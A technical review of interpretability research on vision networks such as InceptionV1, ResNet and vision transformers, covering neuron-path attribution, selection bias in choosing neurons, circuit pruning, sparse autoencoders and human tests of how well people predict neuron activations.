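*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a much smaller set, a path with exactly one neuron per layer. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and most of those in this study have 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. When neurons were scored individually, two models with almost the same architecture had their high-scoring neurons at opposite ends of the network. This puzzling result led Wang and colleagues to want a score for a whole path.

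Their joint attribution score raises the activations of all the neurons on the path together, from zero to their actual values $\bar w_1,\dots,\bar w_L$, and adds up gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\sum_{n}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_L)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the correct class. The search picks the neuron with the highest score in the first layer, then the neuron in the second layer that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on. This is fast, but the search never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss the best path.

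The formula is also flawed because it multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the neurons on the path. Ordinary integrated gradients would multiply each activation only by its own gradient, and the total would equal the change in output. With this formula, a neuron that has no effect on the output can raise the score just by being very active. For example, if $F=w_1$, with $\bar w_1=1$ and $\bar w_2=3$, the output changes by 1 but the score is $(1+3)\times(1+0)=4$. The average score for one of the models was 1.0086, which is more than any probability can change, so the extra terms probably affected the results and are not just a misprint.

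The selected neurons do matter, though. Wang and colleagues set each image's path to zero and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons set to zero | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active in each layer | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Path from an earlier gradient method | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Path with the highest joint score | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

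Losing 26.5 points from only 12 neurons is striking. Doubling the activations on the path instead raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but this isn't a way to improve the model, because the search uses the correct answer to choose the neurons. The comparison lacks the most relevant control, a path made of the neurons with the highest individual scores in each layer. Without it, we can't tell how much the joint score contributes.

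In a pruning experiment, the joint score's advantage over choosing the most active neurons nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues kept five neurons per layer for each class and set the others to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% when they chose neurons by joint score and 53.2% when they chose by activation. Both figures are inflated because the neurons were chosen using each image's true class.

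## Choosing neurons and groups of features to study

A computer can score every neuron in InceptionV1, but to find out what a neuron responds to, a person has to look at pictures and test ideas, which can take minutes or many hours. Researchers therefore study only a few of the 5,488 neurons closely, and how they choose them limits what they can claim about the rest.

### What different samples can show

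Suppose that 80 of the 832 neurons in mixed4e matter a great deal to the network, and that a person could understand 40 of them (50%). Of the other 752, a person could understand 168 (22%). That makes 208 understandable neurons, or 25% of the layer. Depending on how researchers chose their neurons, they would typically see something like this:

| Choice of neurons | Number studied | Understandable |
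|---|---|---|
| The most important | 20 | 10 |
| At random from the layer | 60 | 15 |
| At random, 30 important and 30 others | 60 | 15 and 7 |
| Those with the clearest pictures | 20 | 20 |

A study of only the most important neurons can describe what the network relies on most, as Ghorbani and Zou's did for Inception-v3. It can't show whether those neurons are unusually clear, because it doesn't include other neurons for comparison.

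A random sample of 60 neurons reflects the proportions of the whole layer, within sampling error. But it would include only about six important neurons, too few for a comparison, and it can miss small families of related neurons entirely. If eight neurons in the layer detect the same thing at different angles, the sample has a 55% chance of including none of them.

Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number from each group, gives the best comparison between groups, here 50% against 22%. The pooled figure of 22 out of 60, or 37%, is too high for the whole layer, because important neurons make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the layer. Weighting each group by its share of the layer gives about 25%.

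Researchers also stratify by layer. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, spread a random sample of 60 neurons evenly over the layers of each network they tested. This prevents the largest layers from dominating, but the sample's median isn't the median of the network. In InceptionV1, mixed5b has four times as many neurons as mixed3a, but an even spread would give both layers the same weight.

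Choosing the 20 neurons with the clearest pictures produces a score of 20 out of 20. This shows that the layer contains understandable neurons, but the score would be the same if those 20 were the only ones.

### Curve detectors and other hand-picked neurons

The Circuits project chose its best-known examples by hand. Olah and colleagues started with the curve detectors of mixed3b because these fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors of ears or faces, which many doubt. *Curve detectors*, a later article from the project, gives this disagreement as the reason for studying the family in detail.

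Hand-picking suits that purpose, since one well-established case is enough to refute the view that networks contain no meaningful features. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Besides using feature visualization, photographs and the rotation test, they tested the neurons on artificial curves and found little response to straight lines or sharp corners. They also found that a curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in the previous layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to respond to circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like the original.

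The other examples include neurons that nobody had expected. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the model find the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which researchers had already found in the visual cortex of animals. The contrast points to a weakness of hand-picking, because people more easily notice neurons that do what they expect.

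Generalizing from these examples to a whole layer is much harder. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of study have convinced them that the typical neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, is understandable. They also warn that their essay may give "an overly rosy picture", since polysemantic neurons are common enough to be a major obstacle. Without a random sample, their experience can't be used to estimate what percentage of neurons are understandable.

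Selection can also make unrelated properties look related. Suppose that clarity and importance are unrelated among 100 neurons, so that 25 are clear and important, 25 are only clear, 25 are only important and 25 are neither. Researchers have little reason to write about the neurons that are neither. Among the 75 they write about, half of the clear neurons are important (25 of 50), but all of the unclear ones are (25 of 25). Readers would conclude that the neurons people can't understand matter more. This effect, called Berkson's paradox, is a reason to be careful with published examples when judging the sceptical view that uninterpretable features matter most.

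### Grouping neurons within a layer

Studying neurons one at a time can miss a feature that several of them share, like the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog detectors. One way to find groups is to factorize a layer's activations. Write the activations for an image as a matrix $A$ with a row for each position and a column for each neuron, 196 by 832 for mixed4e. Nonnegative matrix factorization approximates it as a product of two much smaller matrices with no negative entries:

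$$A\approx SV,\qquad S\in\mathbb{R}_{\ge0}^{196\times k},\quad V\in\mathbb{R}_{\ge0}^{k\times832}$$

Each row of $V$ is a group, with a weight for every neuron. The matching column of $S$ maps where in the image the group is active. As a tiny example, take two positions on a dog and one on grass, and three neurons that respond to fur, snouts and leaves:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

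The fur and snout neurons form one group because they are active in the same places and in the same proportion. The leaf neuron forms a group by itself.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan proposed using matrix factorization to group neurons. According to Hohman and colleagues, the two also looked for compatible groups in different layers and were unsure whether they had found the right formulation. Researchers have since run tests with people on the directions found by CRAFT, a related method.

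Factorizing activations doesn't take importance into account. It minimizes the squared error in reconstructing the activations, so it favours neurons with large activations, regardless of how later layers use them. The rescaling that makes weight size an unreliable guide can also change the groups. If a neuron's activations become 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller, the network's output stays the same, but errors on that neuron count 100 times as much in the factorization.

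Another approach is to cluster neurons that respond most strongly to many of the same image patches. The overlap between two neurons can be measured by comparing the lists of the 100 patches that activate each one most. If the lists share 60 patches, the overlap is 60 out of 140 distinct patches, or 43%. This method tends to group neurons that detect the same thing, whereas factorization can group fur with snouts because they appear together.

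NeuroCartography, a 2021 system for exploring InceptionV1, groups neurons that respond similarly, and people judged these groups in its evaluation. Such judgements can show that a group's members look alike, but not that the network relies on the group, because the clustering doesn't use the network's output. The clusters could still help us find duplicate neurons, whose importance Shapley values underrate, and ablate or score them as a single unit.

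### Summit's graph of a class

The SUMMIT system, by Hohman and colleagues, goes further and connects neurons in all nine mixed layers of InceptionV1. It makes one graph for each class as follows:

1. For every photograph of the class, take each neuron's highest activation. Within a layer, divide these values by their sum, then list the neurons from the largest value down until they make up 3% of the total. Count how often each neuron makes the list.
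2. For every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, convolve the earlier neuron's activation map with the weights that connect it to the later one, and take the highest value. This is the earlier neuron's influence. Count how often it is among the five strongest influences on the later neuron.
3. Build a graph with neurons as points and the counts from step 2 as the weights of the connections.
4. Run personalized PageRank on the graph, using the counts from step 1 as starting weights.
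5. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring neurons until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

If the three strongest neurons in a layer have 1.4%, 0.9% and 0.7% of the total, step 1 counts those three. Neurons that are highly active on more photographs get higher counts.

Google developed the PageRank algorithm to rank web pages. It models a walker who moves along connections at random, preferring heavier ones, and occasionally jumps to a new starting point. A neuron's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In the personalized version, the walker jumps more often to neurons with high activation counts. A neuron therefore scores well if it is often highly active or has strong connections from neurons that are.

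People don't usually hold lionfish, which have venomous spines, and the lionfish graph had none of the person detectors that appeared in the tench graph. Its neurons mostly responded to textures such as stripes and quills until the last layers, where one responded to orange fish in water. The graphs also differed in how many neurons they included. In mixed5a, strawberries had a few dominant neurons, while drums had many weaker ones. Zebras and green mambas had only a few important neurons in the middle layers, and Hohman and colleagues suggest that these might be enough to predict the class.

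They didn't test this by ablation, and neither PageRank nor the counts use the class logits.

Hohman and colleagues also excluded five neurons by hand, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, because they scored highly for many classes but seemed to detect nothing relevant. One of them, neuron 67 of mixed3a, responded to the frame of the image. They then recomputed every graph without the five neurons.

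This exclusion makes sense in a tool for exploring how the network represents a class, but it removes the cases that matter for comparing importance with human judgement. The frame neuron might give later layers useful information about position, or it might do nothing. Ablating it would show which, but Hohman and colleagues report no such test. After the exclusion, the neurons ranked as important look easier to interpret than those in the original ranking.

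The system produced graphs for all 1,000 classes in less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Hohman and colleagues presented it to researchers in industry and government laboratories, but they report no controlled experiment on whether its graphs help people understand the network.

### Finding what a neuron depends on

A researcher who has already chosen a neuron can measure how much earlier parts of the network affect it. The calculation is the same as for importance to a class, but uses the neuron's activation instead of the class logit. Hamblin and colleagues used this method to prune connections until only a small circuit for the chosen neuron remained.

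The parts they removed were kernels. A kernel is the part of a filter that connects one input channel to one output channel, so a neuron with 192 input channels has 192 kernels. Each kernel produces its own activation map, and the neuron adds these maps together with its bias. Hamblin and colleagues mostly used a score called ActGrad:

$$S(\theta_j;f,x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

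Here $\theta_j$ is a kernel, $a_{h,w}$ is a value in its $H$ by $W$ activation map, and $f$ is the output we want to preserve. The product inside the bars is gradient times activation. Taking its absolute value before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. If a map has two positions, with products of 2 and −2, the kernel's score is 2, while the signed average would be 0. The absolute value is appropriate because removing a kernel changes the target neuron's activation whether the kernel excites or suppresses it.

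The main experiment covered AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the 2014 Inception network and a version of AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues had trained further to have fewer active connections. For each of the 60 neurons per network:

1. They set $f$ to the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's activation map.
2. They scored every earlier kernel that could affect the neuron on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and added up the scores.
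3. They kept a fixed share of the kernels, from 99% down to 0.1%, and set the rest to zero.
4. They correlated the neuron's activations in the pruned network with its original activations on the 2,000 images.

ActGrad and two other gradient-based scores gave similar results, though ActGrad did slightly better in some settings. All three preserved activations better than choosing kernels by weight size did. This fits the earlier evidence that weight size is an unreliable measure of importance, especially when the target is a single neuron that uses only part of the network.

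The correlations can somewhat overstate how well a circuit reproduces a neuron. Hamblin and colleagues used the same images to choose the kernels and to test the circuit. They also took the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that is most active when the original neuron is least active could get a perfect score.

For neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, they reduced the 12,864 preceding kernels to 13, and the activations still correlated highly with the original ones. Thirteen kernels are few enough to draw the whole path from the pixels. The strongest connections detected a magenta dot to the right of the centre, a much simpler pattern than the neuron's feature visualization suggested.

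This neuron is an illustration, and there is good reason to think that it's an unusual one. Thirteen kernels are 0.1% of the original number. When Hamblin and colleagues pruned many circuits in the modified AlexNet to 0.1%, 80.7% of them had no path left from the image to the neuron. At 0.5%, 29.8% were disconnected, and at 1%, 5.7%. (The comparison isn't exact, because removing dead ends can shrink a circuit further after pruning, so the 13 kernels may come from a milder setting.)

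To see how much neurons vary, they also pruned circuits for all 896 neurons in the last three layers of both versions of AlexNet. With half the kernels removed, every neuron in the modified version had a correlation above 0.99. With fewer kernels, the correlations varied widely, and some neurons were well preserved even with only 0.1% of kernels left. A claim based on all 896 neurons is much stronger than one based on the magenta dot.

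Pruning can also divide one neuron into parts. Neuron 9 in the last convolutional layer of the modified AlexNet responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If both responses came from some hidden similarity, a circuit that preserved one should also preserve the other. Hamblin and colleagues pruned a circuit for each category, and each circuit preserved the neuron's responses to its own category much better than its responses to the other. The two circuits shared most of the first layer and separated after it. As a control, they divided the same images at random into two mixed halves, and the resulting circuits were nearly the same. This supports the view that polysemantic neurons combine separate features.

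This neuron came from an automated search for neurons whose 300 strongest activations fall into distinct clusters. The search is a good way to find candidates for splitting, but it can't show what share of polysemantic neurons would split as cleanly as this one.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single image and work forwards through the network. Their starting neurons are those whose activation on this image is in the top 1% of their activations over all images. For each starting neuron $c$, they look for neurons $t$ in the next layer that pass two tests. Ablating $c$ must lower the activation of $t$ by an unusually large amount:

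$$\max\big(0,\;y_t(x)-y_t(x;\,y_c\leftarrow0)\big)$$

The two neurons must also share more of their top-activating images than average:

$$\frac{|T_c\cap T_t|}{|T_c|}$$

where $T_c$ and $T_t$ are the sets of top images. Every neuron that passes becomes a new starting point, and the search continues until it finds no further connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

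Kwon and colleagues then set the neurons in the circuits to zero for 100 random ImageNet images and measured the average logit. They compared this with removing the same number of random neurons, or of neurons outside the circuits:

| Network | Intact | Random neurons removed | Circuit neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
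| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

The circuits matter to the output, with an average drop of 8.6 compared with 2.4 for random neurons. But the circuits start from neurons that are exceptionally active on the image, and setting an active neuron to zero usually affects the output more than zeroing an inactive one. A better control would be equally active neurons that failed the two connection tests. Without that control, we can't tell how much the connections add to the choice of starting neurons. The experiment also doesn't show that the circuits are sufficient, because Kwon and colleagues removed only some of the neurons outside them.

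In a study, 33 participants rated the circuits on average 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for representing what several images had in common. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate. However, the method had already discarded connections between neurons with dissimilar top images, including many that people would have found strange. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strongly associated connections may still be difficult to interpret. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how understandable the network's strong connections are in general.

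One example shows how such circuits might be useful. ResNet50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the logit for schipperke, and so did doubling the activations of a circuit related to black objects and dogs.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

The groups so far are sets of neurons, sometimes with weights. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions, which are combinations of activations across a layer, and it can learn many more directions than the layer has neurons. It approximates the activations $x$ at one image position as

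$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping most of the strengths at zero, for example by penalizing their sum. One neuron can then contribute to several features, and one feature can draw on several neurons.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers whose neurons the Circuits project had sorted into families. For mixed3b, the main experiments used only the 5×5 branch, where earlier work had found the curve detectors. That branch has 96 neurons, and the autoencoder had eight features for each neuron, or 768 in total.

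Curve detectors were a sensible choice for this test. They respond to different orientations, so we can predict from a gap between two neighbours what a missing detector should respond to. Gorton measured responses to artificial curves and found features that matched the known neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. Although this family is probably the best studied in InceptionV1, the hand-picked version was incomplete because some of the curve detectors weren't individual neurons.

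Gorton also found that the autoencoder split some neurons into simpler features. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and it split into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on feature strengths, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third was left over from an imperfect split.

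Gorton avoided another kind of selection bias by looking at images from ten activation levels, spaced evenly up to each feature's maximum. The nine images that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more consistent than it is, because the feature may respond to something else at moderate levels.

Gorton chose the examples by hand and didn't use importance to the output as a criterion. Gorton believes that they represent a general trend but doesn't claim to have shown this systematically.

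A later experiment in the same paper used all of mixed3b. Some features barely involved the 5×5 branch, others were concentrated there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch will therefore miss part of many features.

Gorton also found that Lucent, a PyTorch version of the Lucid library, introduced a small error into one of InceptionV1's normalization steps, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected it before running the experiments. Anyone combining importance scores with human ratings should check for such errors, even if both studies reportedly used the Lucid weights.

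*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* continues this work in mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders cover whole layers, with 16 features per neuron, or 8,192 in mixed4c. They keep the 32 largest strengths at each position and set the others to zero, instead of using a penalty. The study found animal features in the 5×5 branches, and also found that colour features in mixed4d drew heavily on a 1×1 branch.

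The study also traced a circuit from animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through animal faces in mixed4c, to fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Ablation helped to find such links by removing the activations most related to a feature and showing which activations in the next layer changed most. This measures the effect of one feature on another, but the study didn't measure effects on the class logits.

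Two details weaken the evidence for specialized branches. Training used only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, which leaves out most backgrounds. ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, so we would expect many animal features in such a sample. The study also treats a mixed4c feature as specialized because about 40% of its norm, the overall size of its weights, lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If the figure is a share of the squared weights, an even spread would give 12.5%, so 40% is high. If it is a ratio of ordinary norms, an even spread would give $\sqrt{0.125}$, or about 35%, and 40% would be unremarkable. The study presents its features as examples of a trend, not as a full classification.

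### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders trained on activations have the same limitation as matrix factorization. They reproduce large activations accurately whether or not the network makes use of them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, address this by applying a sparse autoencoder to importance scores. They call the method CODEC, and for an image classifier it works as follows:

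1. For each image, compute every neuron's contribution to the highest logit, using integrated gradients with ten steps.
2. Add up each neuron's contributions over all positions and set negative totals to zero.
3. Collect the totals for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in a matrix of images by neurons.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the matrix from a set of modes, which are groups of neurons whose contributions tend to occur together.

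Contributions are in units of the logit, so rescaling a neuron no longer changes the result. Importance therefore determines the groups directly in this method.

At every layer tested in ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activations were. Modes derived from contributions also correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations did, especially in the middle layers. As Melander and colleagues stress, the autoencoder had no access to class labels, but the contributions were to the logit of the class that the network predicted, which is often the correct one. In the last layer of a network like InceptionV1, such contributions already include the predicted class's own weights, so some of the stronger correlation was inevitable.

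The ablation results are better evidence. Melander and colleagues found the mode that correlated most with a class and removed the neurons with the largest weights in it. Compared with the same procedure using activation modes, this required removing fewer neurons to reduce accuracy on the class, and it did less damage to other classes. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of a layer's neurons, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on them and left other classes largely unaffected. When the researchers kept only neurons chosen from these modes, the network could recognize the spiders but little else.

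Their experiment on a vision transformer separates activity from importance even more clearly. In the later layers, activation modes correlated strongly with particular classes. Yet removing the main channels of these modes from the transformer's token features, the running representation that each layer updates, harmed other classes more than the class in question. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carry information about a class while working against it. Someone who chose channels by how closely their activity followed a class would have picked the wrong ones. (These tests were fairly small, with ten images for each class and ten target classes in each of six trials.)

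Melander and colleagues did not apply the method to InceptionV1, although the method would suit its mixed layers. They also kept only positive totals, which left out neurons that reduce the highest logit. For example, on a photograph of a sorrel horse with striped shadows on its flank, the hypothetical stripes neuron in mixed4e would lower the sorrel logit, and the modes would not include that effect.

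## Human tests of what a neuron responds to

If a person understands what a neuron responds to, they should be able to predict which new images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. To their knowledge, they were the first to measure how well people can predict activations in a network's intermediate layers.

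### One forced-choice trial

Neuron 720 of mixed5a appears to respond to birds, since its synthesized images show bird-like shapes. A trial for this neuron would go as follows:

1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly on one side, and nine that activate it weakly on the other. The references are either all photographs or all synthesized images.
2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the neuron strongly and the other weakly.
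3. The participant picks the query that they think activates the neuron strongly, by clicking a number next to it from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident).
4. The screen reveals the correct answer.

A neuron's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. Participants never have to say what the neuron responds to, so a correct answer counts the same whether they noticed feathers in all the strong references or just felt that one query fit better.

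To choose the photographs, Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by the neuron's average activation over all positions. The strong query came from ranks 91 to 110, and the weak one from the bottom 20. A small bug prevented them from using ranks 111 to 200 as planned. They deliberately made the task easy because they wanted to know how helpful the reference images could be at best.

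They measured activations before the ReLU, where one photograph may give a neuron a value of −10 and another −1, but later layers receive zero in both cases. The weak reference images may therefore share an obvious theme that makes no difference to the rest of the network.

### Results on InceptionV1

The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 neurons. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 of these at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the nine mixed layers. They picked the other nine by hand, one per layer, because these neurons' visualizations were easy to interpret. Each participant judged every neuron with photographs as references, with synthesized images as references and with no references, and saw different queries each time.

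They used the Lucid copy of InceptionV1 and mention that its 3×3 branch in mixed4a has 204 neurons instead of 208. This probably explains why Dhamdhere and colleagues counted four fewer neurons than the 2014 design has.

Accuracy was close to 50% without reference images. It rose to 82% with synthesized images and 92% with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs.

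A second experiment varied the number of references and added people without a technical background. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the main comparison online. The margins are two standard errors:

| Participants | Neurons | References | Photographs | Synthesized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
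| 10 specialists | 45 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| 10 specialists, 13 lay people | 80 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| The same 23 people | 80 | 1 strong | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| 260 crowd workers | 9 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Participants consistently did better with photographs, but the score for synthesized images fell by ten points between the first two experiments. The nine hand-picked neurons in the first experiment can't fully explain the drop. Even if participants had always got those nine right, and the other 36 right 72% of the time, the average would have been about 78%. Expertise is also an unlikely explanation, because specialists and lay people did about equally well in the second experiment. The second experiment may have included harder neurons, which the margins don't account for because they only describe differences between participants.

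Participants performed well in most layers and in all four branches. There was no clear trend from early to late layers, although mixed3a and mixed5b seemed slightly harder. Participants scored slightly higher on hand-picked neurons than on random ones, but the difference was significant only when Borowski and colleagues combined the two kinds of reference. With photographs, participants already did so well on random neurons that there was little room for higher scores on hand-picked ones, so the small gap is weak evidence that the attractive examples in publications are typical.

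Scores for individual neurons are much less reliable than these averages, because each is based on ten answers per kind of reference. If people can judge a neuron correctly 80% of the time, they will get all ten answers right in about 11% of experiments and six or fewer right in 12%. Neuron 720 of mixed5a scored ten out of ten with both kinds of reference. Neuron 451 of mixed4d scored four out of ten with synthesized images and nine with photographs, while neuron 844 of mixed5b showed the reverse pattern. Whether a neuron counts as understandable can therefore depend on which pictures people see.

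### Covering part of a photograph

Many of the easiest neurons had references that contrasted two kinds of object, such as dogs and humans, or food and cats. If the strong references show dogs and one of the queries is a dog, the choice is obvious. But the neuron may respond only to snouts, or to fur of a certain texture. People can answer correctly whichever explanation they assume, because these features occur together in the photographs.

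Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut by making both query images from the same photograph. They covered part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the area. They placed the square where it lowered the neuron's activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

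The instructions used neuron 720 again, with two copies of a photograph of a bird and a dog by the water, one with the bird covered and one with the dog covered. The copy with the dog covered is the right answer, because covering the bird removes what the neuron responds to. Recognizing the kind of scene doesn't help, because both copies show the same scene.

The experiment covered 18 neurons, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each mixed layer, all of them from the random part of the first experiment. In total, 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers completed more than 12,000 trials. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, Zimmermann and colleagues had 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference:

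| References | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important part | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

This result counts against the argument that synthesized images, unlike photographs, show what causes a neuron's activation. If people could use that causal information, synthesized images should help them more than photographs do to predict the effect of removing something. People did no better with synthesized images than with photographs, and only about seven points better than with no references.

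Simple rules that ignore the neuron did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, or the one in which the square covered the more uniform area, scored 63%. Three of the researchers judged which object was the main one, and taking their majority vote would have raised the first rule's score to 70%, higher than the crowd workers' score with any references. Voting averages out individual mistakes, though, so 63% is the fairer comparison. Neurons in an image classifier often respond to something on the main object, and a participant can exploit this without knowing anything about the particular neuron.

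Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often two people gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.33 among participants who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no references, and 0.14 among those who saw synthesized images. Participants were equally accurate with both kinds of reference, but they seem to have drawn less consistent conclusions from the synthesized images.

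For most neurons, accuracy was close to or just above 50%. It was much higher for a few, including neuron 743 of mixed5a, which seems to respond to yellow and black. It was clearly below 50% for neuron 430 of mixed3b, so that neuron's pictures or the photographs must have suggested the wrong feature.

People can score low even when they understand the neuron. If a feature is spread across the photograph, no single square covers it, and both copies activate the neuron about equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two activations were further apart, especially in the pooling branch. The square's fixed shape and size also limit how precisely it can isolate a feature. The experiment therefore shows that people's understanding is limited in one respect, but the 67% accuracy doesn't directly measure how much they understood.

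### Nine networks and the collapse with harder queries

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original task with two different photographs again to compare nine networks. These included InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet, and several larger convolutional networks and vision transformers. Two of the models were first trained on 400 million captioned images. For each network, the researchers drew 84 neurons at random, choosing first a layer and then a neuron within it. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the final layers of the Inception modules.

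With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, had slightly lower scores. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthesized images were again less helpful than photographs for every network where the researchers tested them. (They left out the transformers because they didn't trust the available method for making the images.)

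The 80% accuracy depends heavily on the extreme queries. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They kept the same references but took the query photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the very end. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people shown synthesized images did hardly better than guessing. Neurons that had been easy to judge with extreme queries were not necessarily easy with the less extreme ones.

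The harder questions may show that people never really understood these neurons, but the questions would be unfair if moderate activations came from a different feature than the strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this possibility. They found that activations form a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so they expected the same behaviour throughout the range.

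However, the test could be unfair even if the distribution is smooth. Each ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the images. Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to one breed of dog and only weakly to anything else. Its strongest activations will come from that breed, but a query from the 99th percentile will show something else. A participant who had correctly identified the breed could then only guess. The collapse therefore doesn't show that participants were wrong about the strongest activations. It is still important, because most of a neuron's activity lies outside its top 1% of images, and people can't predict much of that activity from the usual references.

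Zimmermann and colleagues also released the experiment's data publicly as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. The dataset covers 767 neurons from all nine networks and contains the query and reference images, along with each participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. About 76,000 of its more than 130,000 responses passed all the quality checks. Anyone can use the dataset to compute an interpretability score for each neuron, including those in GoogLeNet.

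Each neuron has 30 responses per condition from different people. This is a clear improvement on ten, but the standard error is still about 7 percentage points for a neuron with a true accuracy of 80%. We can distinguish a neuron that scores 55% from one that scores 95%, but not one at 76% from one at 84%. Testing the roughly 7,000 neurons that the researchers count in GoogLeNet would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, so they hope others will use the data to develop automatic scores.

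They tested whether people would find a neuron easier if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image or if it was active on few images. Neither property was reliably related to the scores. A neuron's depth in the network didn't predict them well either, except in the two models trained on captioned images, where later layers were easier.

### Answers by elimination

Participants can also find the strong query by ruling out the weak one. If the weak references all show corn, and one of the queries shows corn, then the other query must be the strong one, whatever it shows. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment described this strategy.

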